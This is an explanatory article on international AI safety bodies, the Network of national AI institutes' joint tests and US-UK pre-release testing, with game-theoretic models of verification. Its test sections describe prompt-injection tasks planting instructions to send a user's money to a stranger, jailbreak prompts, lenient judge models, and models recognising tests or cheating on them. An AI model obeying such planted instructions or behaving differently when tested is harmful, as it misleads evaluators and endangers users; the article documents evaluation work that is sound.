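# Would joint international AI safety bodies coordinate in practice or only signal it?

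## What joint AI safety bodies are for, and what would count as coordination

Joint AI safety bodies are the organisations, networks and standing arrangements through which several governments, sometimes with companies and researchers, try to manage the risks of advanced AI together. Most of their work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Calls for such bodies multiplied in 2023. That spring Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries agreed to commission a joint scientific report.

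The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that by March of that year the search for one agency to do everything had faded. It forecast a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, none in charge of the rest. Its reasons were that some tasks need every country to take part and others only a few, and that loose arrangements can start work long before anyone ratifies a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, where a government that dislikes one body turns to another or founds a rival. Events have roughly matched this forecast.

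Governments join these bodies readily, but membership may or may not change what they or their AI developers do. Defining what would count as evidence either way takes some care.

### Four kinds of body

In shared testing, technical staff from several countries evaluate the same models and compare methods and results. The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) do this. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. Most people have in mind a channel between the United States and China. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, cite as a precedent the hotline between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

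A joint commission is a standing body in which the parties to an agreement settle questions about how the agreement works and whether each party is keeping it. For limits on AI, the examples are still proposals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one of them, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Somebody would have to rule on disputed counts, which is a commission's job. Lastly, some bodies set standards or inspect, and the best-known proposal for one is an "IAEA for AI".

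Shared tests and incident channels are meant mostly to supply information, on the assumption that governments that know more will act better. Commissions and inspectorates are for situations where more information does not help, because a party that fully understands what the others are doing might still prefer to cheat.

Supporters rely heavily on precedent, especially from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ a great deal, partly because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair reason to study precedents, though it gives no reason to expect the same results.

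At present, more countries are set up to take part in international AI safety mechanisms than to respond to risks together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, compares 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing standards and evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. These figures count arrangements, not conduct, and the 24 countries are not a random sample, so they cannot establish whether countries behave differently as a result. But a country with no procedure for warning others will probably not warn them quickly.

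### What members would have done anyway

Coordination in practice means that states or developers act differently than they would have without the joint body. This definition adapts one from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which defines the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

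Downs and colleagues were answering a group of scholars they called the managerial school, which included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, that punishment has little to do with it, and that lapses usually come from vague wording or lack of means. They concluded that it is better to help and persuade states than to threaten them. Downs and colleagues did not dispute the compliance record, but they compared it to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can keep without much trouble.

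Judging an AI body by its members' compliance can lead to the same mistake. Suppose ten developers promise a new body that they will test whether their models can help with cyberattacks before releasing them, and a year later all ten are doing it. If nine of them already ran such tests before signing, and the tenth had already hired staff to run them, the body has changed nothing despite perfect compliance.

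Nobody can observe what would have happened without the joint body, so it has to be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines, the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. The state of affairs at signing is a poor baseline for AI because developers' practices change from year to year with or without an agreement, so a before-and-after comparison will credit the body with changes that were coming anyway. The trend is a better baseline, though there are only a few years of it to project from. A documented decision is better than either baseline, where one exists, such as a release date that moved after a joint test, with documents that give the reason.

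Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that where no strong institution can enforce promises, coordination mechanisms should be judged by whether they measurably improve on the status quo, not by whether they offer guarantees. A small but real change can therefore meet a strict counterfactual test.

Whether a body appears to coordinate also depends on what is measured. *Implementation of international environmental commitments* (Andresen, 1996) studied the environmental regimes for the North Sea and North-East Atlantic and for the Baltic, and separated their outputs (decisions) from their outcome (changed behaviour) and their impact (the state of the sea). Both regimes scored rather high on outputs, which are also the easiest of the three to measure. An AI body's outputs are its declarations, meetings, test protocols and reports. Its outcome is any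 resulting change in what a developer or a ministry does, such as holding back a model, fixing a flaw or warning a rival. Its impact is any reduction in the likelihood of harm, which is almost impossible to measure because the worst harms have not happened.

Coordination in practice is judged by its outcome, but a body can coordinate its members without reducing the risk. For instance, they might all adopt the same test, and the test might miss the danger.

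### Signals, cheap and costly

Signalling means joining, signing or announcing in order to show others an intention or a quality, whether or not behaviour changes. A government may want to look responsible, peaceful or important enough to be included.

But an insincere government can use the same words. Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if a government gives up nothing by making it. A costly signal, which requires a sacrifice to send or brings a penalty if the government goes back on it, is more believable. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that voters will punish them if they back out. Or they can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever they do later. In Fearon's model, leaders never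 bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

Researchers at CSET applied Fearon's scheme to AI. A public commitment to test and evaluate models ties hands, and a large investment in testing facilities sinks costs. They also count later costs, such as continued payments for verification. There is some evidence that politicians read costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli Knesset, which found that both of Fearon's types of signal affected how leaders and the public judged a country's resolve.

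Resolve is about threats, but AI safety bodies deal mostly in promises of restraint, which are harder to make believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States on course for AI so powerful that it could threaten the survival of other states. They argue that sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from being trusted until it is strong enough to strike, so it would willingly accept the same costs. Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain, and voters may not care to punish a leader for letting down a foreign adversary. The real situation is closer to one in which adversaries are unsure what AI can do and what America wants. Patell and Guest think the task is easier under that uncertainty, because a modest increase in confidence may be enough.

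A government can have self-interested reasons to want a body that does nothing. It gets credit from voters and allies while its developers carry on as before, and it can point to the existing forum when somebody proposes something stricter. Mengesha observes that companies resist written triggers for action because these limit managers' discretion, while vagueness preserves bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Governments presumably see their own commitments in much the same way.

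An inactive body may still have been set up in good faith, though. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard case of cheap talk, but they also think diplomacy provides the forums and relationships through which governments can later negotiate costlier commitments. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) used a model of crisis bargaining to show that even costless statements can affect how adversaries perceive each other's intentions.

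One act can also signal and coordinate at once. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, and it raises the chance of winning if war comes. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, put both effects into a single model and found that bluffing becomes possible, which it is not in models with only one of them. The nearest thing in AI is a government that pays for a national testing institute and lends its staff to joint exercises. The spending is a signal, and the staff can also find things. Proof that a government joined for the sake of appearances is therefore not proof that the body is useless. (Sincere members do not make it useful, either.)

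### Two games

Whether information is enough, or somebody must also check compliance and punish violations, depends on what each member would gain by not cooperating. Two simple games show the difference. In both, two governments each decide whether the frontier models built on their territory go through thorough tests before release or skip them. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the government that receives them.

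| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 each | 3 each |
| Both skip | 2 each | 1 each |
| Payoff to a lone tester | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff to a lone skipper | 3 | 5 |

In the trust dilemma, both governments do best if both test, but the worst outcome for either is to test alone. Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other testing. Testing then yields 4*p* on average, and skipping yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is at least as good as skipping once *p* reaches 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from skipping, so it skips, even though both governments would prefer that both test. If shared information raises its confidence to 70%, testing becomes the better choice, by 2.8 to 2.7, without any threats.

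The information has to be evidence, though. Even a government that means to skip testing has a motive to promise it, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if it persuades its partner to test. A government learns more from seeing its partner's results, or from having its own staff in the room, than from a promise.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to artificial superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing risks war, loss of control of the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. On the reading that fits the paper's argument, a lone racer gets 2 and a country that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice for each country if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above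 1 in 9. This threshold is much lower than 2/3 because the payoff for mutual restraint is so much higher than the others.

Some experimental evidence supports the more pessimistic view. In the climate games that Mengesha cites, players must together invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. Investment collapses when they do not know where the catastrophe begins or how bad it would be, even among people who prefer the cooperative result and understand the stakes. Nobody knows where catastrophe would begin with AI either.

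In the prisoner's dilemma, even full confidence that the partner will test gives neither side a reason to test, because skipping is better whatever the partner does. Skipping yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner skips. So both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. Each country values its capability relative to its rival's, and alignment work slows capability down, so each cuts that work to the minimum it can get away with.

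Here only an expected penalty changes the incentive to skip testing. A party that skips while its partner tests gains 2, so the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 2. That is also enough when the partner skips, since the gain is then only 1. If inspectors catch a skipper 4 times in 10, the penalty must be at least 5, since 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3, which equals the payoff from testing. If they catch a skipper 1 time in 10, the penalty must be at least 20, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large that a great power would agree to in advance.

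Detecting violations is the job of verification, which means checking by agreed methods that a party is doing what it promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the possibility that states would spend billions of dollars to evade it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a regime's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat takes the route where capture is least likely. Inspectors who audit declared data centres well but cannot find secret ones will catch few violations.

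Gan works through a fuller version for a pause between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, before the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that attempts a secret breakout gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. A detection chance of about 32% is therefore enough to make cheating no better than complying (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 comes to about 2.5), but at that threshold an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Even if both conditions are met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and did not base them on data.

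More ambitious promises need heavier penalties. In a tariff example from Downs and colleagues, two periods of retaliation for cheating are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The underlying dispute is whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that got ahead alone would be better off than if everyone had held back, or a trust dilemma, in which it would not. The answer may well differ by issue. Two governments that both fear an AI-assisted terrorist attack are probably in something like a trust dilemma over warning each other, but they may be in a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down their best developers. An incident channel could be all they need to exchange warnings, but it would do nothing to slow those developers down.

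### Five tests

This reference assembled the five tests below from the ideas above; no single source contains them.

| Test | A body passes if | A body fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its people, or its members' experts, examine the models, records or sites themselves | They work from published material and the developer's own summaries |
| Capacity | It has the staff, money, computing power and authority to finish the work while the result still matters | It can organise meetings and little else |
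| Unwelcome findings | It has reported something that a member or a developer would have preferred to keep quiet | Members or developers can block awkward results, or none ever appear |
| Endurance under strain | The work goes on through a diplomatic quarrel, a change of government or a budget cut | The work stops, even if the meetings continue |
| Changed behaviour | A state or developer delayed, altered, stopped or disclosed something, and there is good evidence that it would not have done so otherwise | Members do what they already did or had planned to do |

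Changed behaviour is the decisive test because it is what coordination in practice means. The other four are earlier signs of changed behaviour. They are useful because decisive evidence tends to come late or stay secret, and people have to decide in the meantime whether a young body deserves money and trust.

Access and capacity determine the chance of detecting defection, which shapes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. They also supply the evidence that can resolve a trust dilemma. The test about unwelcome findings matters because a finding kept private deters nobody. On endurance, Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady investment decays into periodic check-ins that provide neither early warning nor usable intelligence. Patell and Guest add that a government's aims shift as its personnel change, so a promise from one administration is weak evidence of what the next will do.

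The early signs can mislead in both directions. An institute might have full access, good staff and many embarrassing findings, all of them about flaws that the developer was going to fix anyway. A hotline needs no laboratory and hardly any staff, yet a single call at the right moment could pass the decisive test. Deterrence is harder to judge, because inspectors who deter every violation will have nothing unwelcome to report. Their clean record is evidence of compliance only if they had the access and capacity to catch a violation.

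## The joint tests run by the network of national AI institutes

The Network is the most developed example of joint testing so far. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, each represented by a government body that works on testing AI models. China is not a member, though it has its own evaluation bodies.

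China's absence limits what the tests can achieve. In a trust dilemma, shared results help most when they come from the government whose conduct is in doubt. The network's members are mostly American allies and partners, so their joint tests can do little to reduce mistrust between the United States and China.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and took the word "safety" out of the network's name. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, described a new focus on the science of measurement and named Britain as Network Coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the change as a move away from a narrower concern with "institutional safety frameworks". By contrast, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,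 Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American member, says one aim of taking part is to "counter authoritarian influence".

The American member has changed its name too. It helped to found the Network as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Network has outlasted a change of American government and two renamings of a founding member, which is some evidence that it can last. Dropping "safety" from the name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

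Staying in the Network and joining its tests are different things, though, as the three published exercises show.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| American role | Joint leader | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | None |
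| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, two in each part |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking tasks | AI agents in nine languages, hacking tasks |

Lists of participants in the second exercise differ on whether the United States took part. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) leaves it out, while the Network's own summary from the time credits it with input on one part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role in every exercise and matches the table on this point. It found no fourth exercise up to October 2026. Singapore and South Korea have since tested agents together, but as a bilateral project.

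### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, a trial run, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anybody could already download, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the benchmarks, two of them especially, were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. It accepted this because the purpose was to find out what happens when three governments run the same test.

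The three institutes got different scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, although they all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The American score was 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. Staff then exchanged code and logs and read through the transcripts together. The gap came from the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text, and from limits on how long the model's reasoning could run. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

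The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests whether a model makes up answers when some questions about a passage can't be answered from it. This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, the British with no examples and the Singaporean with four. The scores, which combine precision and completeness, were 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain.

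The American figure is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British figure is closer to what it does when somebody simply asks. Both are legitimate things to measure, and the difference between them was not caused by a bug. But if a treaty set a limit at 80, the same model would exceed it on the American test and not on the British one.

The Americans ran the third benchmark alone. It covered fourteen languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and based the next exercise on that conclusion.

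### February 2025: ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English set had about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, though some languages got only part of the set.

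Singapore ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its own testing software. A third AI model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not and noted whether it was a refusal. Staff who knew the language marked the same answers by hand, and where the marks differed, the human one counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally worse than in English, but within about 10–15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

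The findings about the judge are probably more valuable. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Usually the model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge passed the answer, but the human marker failed it.

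The best argument for doing such work jointly is that no single institute would have found this easily, because it takes people who can read all ten languages.

Translation caused problems that software settings could not fix. The Canadian institute marked the Cantonese answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer made sense. One tested whether the model would refuse to violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues also concede that the results rest on one run per language and, for most languages, very few markers.

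Britain led a separate part on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and on a benchmark the French had developed internally. Having learned from the first exercise, the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand and all used Britain's Inspect software, which made the results much quicker to compare. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary released in Paris that month, warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

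### July 2025: agents, and a comparison to handle carefully

An AI agent is a model that can plan several steps ahead and take actions through software tools, such as sending an email or moving money. Nine members tested agents in the third exercise. The United States was not among them, and the published reports do not explain why. However, the cybersecurity part used a version of Cybench that the US institute, CAISI, had built.

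*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks for an AI agent, each in nine languages, about leaking sensitive information and committing fraud. The agent's tools were simulated, so its actions could do no real harm. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but risky, such as to post a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. People marked the agent's whole sequence of actions, and two judge models marked it separately.

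The larger model, which has closed weights, passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. The smaller model, which anyone can download, passed between about 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. The report presents these results alongside a figure of about 99% from the February exercise on conversation. That figure was the best result for any combination of model and type of risk, so it should be compared with the best such result for agents, which was about 60–70%, and not with the larger model's 57%.

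Even that comparison is loose, because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. Seah and colleagues say only that the results may point to greater safety problems with agents. The sample was also so small that a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The exercise's definition of a pass is a further problem. In the third group of tasks, an agent failed if it could not work the tools, and in both innocent groups it failed if it refused the innocent request. Execution failures occurred in about 30% of innocent tasks in English. An agent could therefore score badly through incompetence without harming anybody. The direction of the result is plausible, but we can learn little from the size of the drop.

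The judges did worse than in February. One disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers.

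Giving agents tools created new ways for the "same" test to differ. Translators had to decide which parts of the code to translate, and sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which then broke. An imitation of GitHub's search function did not accept the search terms that the real site does. Agents occasionally noticed that the setting was artificial. One, told to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, did so and added a note about using such simulations responsibly. This kind of failure is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the agent would have done if it had believed the application was real.

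In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks. They first checked that their set-ups matched, then changed one thing at a time. Small changes mostly mattered little, contrary to what the first exercise suggested. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models work in), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. One model got worse as testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The other hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already constrained its output.

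This is only partly reassuring. UK AISI cautions that the tests covered few models and variations, that their statistical power was limited, and that a tight token limit could well hold back a more capable agent. It also reports that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

### What became standard, and who ran the tests

The institutes fixed a fair number of problems over these nine months. They began agreeing on prompts before the tests instead of comparing them afterwards. Singapore wrote marking guides and a calculator that computed scores the same way for every language. After February the members used two judge models instead of one and stopped showing human markers the judge's verdict alongside the answer, since it might sway them.

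Much of the consistency, however, came from having one institute do the work. Adan and colleagues found that the leaders of each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya, for example, marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in February. By July its staff had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks familiar in Kenya into the test, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guides. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, so national wealth can't fully explain which countries did. Adan and colleagues add that the reports may be incomplete and that either country may have chosen its role.

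Who runs the joint tests matters for coordination, because if ten governments endorse a result that one of them produced, they are trusting that one. Comparability would require several institutes to run the same test separately and get the same answer, which has seldom happened. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests in February with slightly different computing arrangements, and three members matched their baseline runs in July. An institute that cannot run a test itself cannot check a developer's or a partner's figures.

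### The consensus statement and the guidance

Since July 2025 the Network has published documents instead of test results. The first, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came out in February 2026 and reported what members had agreed in San Diego. There are eight points:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them.
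- Match the settings to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- Build in quality checks, such as reading the transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.
- Make results robust and general, and give estimates of uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly any scientist would object to these, and the members gave up very little by agreeing to them. The five open questions are more interesting. Members had not settled what evaluators should put first when money and time are short, how much they should publish when details might help somebody misuse a model, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Although the group began as a network of safety institutes, it had also not settled the large question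 of whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm.

It is also unclear how much of the consensus the Network created. NIST wrote that the agreement reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing recently released for comment. The Network may have spread one member's standards to nine others, which would be coordination of a sort. But the members may just as well have agreed to what the largest of them was already doing, much as states sign treaties they expect to keep anyway.

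The second document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is fuller. It appeared in July, when the members met in Seoul. It is for outside organisations that test models for governments or companies, and it covers tests that a computer can mark. Several of its instructions deal with problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should always mark every model the same way. They may vary the prompts if they want to find out what each model is capable of, which is a sensible answer to the disagreement over SQuAD 2.0. They should also check an AI judge against human markers on a representative sample.

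Other instructions are meant to prevent inflated or misleading scores. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions, with 70–80% of the total as a starting point, and report results from the rest, which they have not looked at. They should also keep complete logs, check whether models cheat by finding the answers, and report any sign that a model has recognised it is being tested.

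The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also does not explain how to interpret results or what score should cause concern. The last joint exercise was entirely about agents, but the guidance refers readers to other publications on them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

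None of this is binding. The guidance lists what evaluators should do, but it has no reporting requirement and no procedure for checking whether they do it. It doesn't require developers to give evaluators access or members to use it in their own countries.

Some members have also written their own papers on the open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, belongs to a series that includes papers from the EU, France and Singapore. According to UK AISI's summary, the French paper advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. This is good advice, but it fits the joint exercises badly because no decision depended on any of them.

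### Whether anybody used the results

A sceptic can build a strong case from the Network's own reports. The institutes relied mostly on published tests, and the models they named were already available to the public. The British and American institutes do test unreleased models, but under separate arrangements. The February report names its two models without matching them to their scores, and the July report does not name its models at all, so no developer could be held to account for its results. Vij and colleagues list a few lessons for developers but concede that developers may already know some of them. The Network has therefore done poorly at publishing unwelcome findings, because it reported weaknesses in a form that embarrassed nobody.

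The best reply is that test results have to be comparable before they can have consequences. Evaluators outside the Network also describe their science as immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as testers move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, also describes an emerging consensus across countries that today's evaluations fall short.

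The first exercise supports this reply. Three capable institutes tested the same model on school maths, and one institute's score was off by more than six points because of how its software handled the answers. A government could not justify holding back a product or accusing a rival of breaking an agreement on the basis of such a score. Nobody could enforce a shared limit on what models can do until the institutes had fixed this problem.

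The reply is right about the order of the work. But it could be used to justify methods research indefinitely unless that research makes progress, and the recent pace is discouraging. The second exercise came three months after the first, and the third five months after the second. No exercise followed for at least fifteen months, while agents became far more capable. The guidance published in that time deals with a simpler kind of test than the institutes had already attempted. If measurement were leading towards decisions, we would expect the exercises to become more frequent and demanding, and a regulator eventually to ask for one.

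The published record contains no such request, and no case of a developer delaying, changing or withdrawing a model because of a joint test. This is unsurprising for models already on the market, though a developer could still have strengthened its safeguards in Japanese or Kiswahili after February 2025, and one may have done so without announcing it.

The Network's guidance is most likely to have a real effect through the EU. The Network notes in the guidance that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The EU's AI Office is a member of the Network, and if it judged companies' evaluations by the Network's methods, the guidance would start to matter to developers. So far, the code does not refer to the guidance. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has recommended the guidance at home in *Best practice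 for automated evaluation of large language models*, but this falls far short of relying on it.

The institutes changed their marking methods between exercises because of what they had found together, and the public can use the February test questions through Moonshot. Since these are state bodies, this is coordination in practice, though on a small scale and among testers. Joint work has also continued despite the pause in the larger exercises. Singapore AISI describes the test with South Korea, in which agents worked through 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Some agents completed the job correctly but mishandled private data, which a test of the finished work alone would have missed.

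## British and American joint testing before release

Testing a model before release can do more than the Network's tests of public models, because the developer can still fix the model or withhold it. The American and British institutes jointly published two such tests in late 2024, and both have since continued to test unreleased models under their own arrangements with the companies.

### The agreement, and how a test works

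The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

This modest promise could not give either institute access to unreleased models, because the companies that owned them were not parties to it. In August 2024 the American institute made separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the institute would receive new models before and after their release. Tech Monitor reported that the American institute also planned to work with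 the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

A joint test starts when the company gives both institutes temporary access to a version of the model. US AISI and UK AISI's *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), the technical report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes one such test. Staff tried out their evaluations on a practice set of tasks, read the results and corrected any prompts or software that had held the model back. Then they ran the full set. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

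The company alone decided whether to release the model. The institutes cautioned in their report that the results do not indicate whether any system is safe or appropriate for release, so neither institute was approving or rejecting the release. They published their results after the models were released. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published on 18 December.

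### The two joint tests of 2024

Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The test of Claude also covered safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the main scores and those of the best comparison model in each test.

| | Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
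|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hacking tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| American machine-learning tasks (average improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

One cell has two figures because the sources differ. NIST's summary puts o1 ten points behind the best comparison model on the British hacking tasks, but the technical report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), puts both at 46%.

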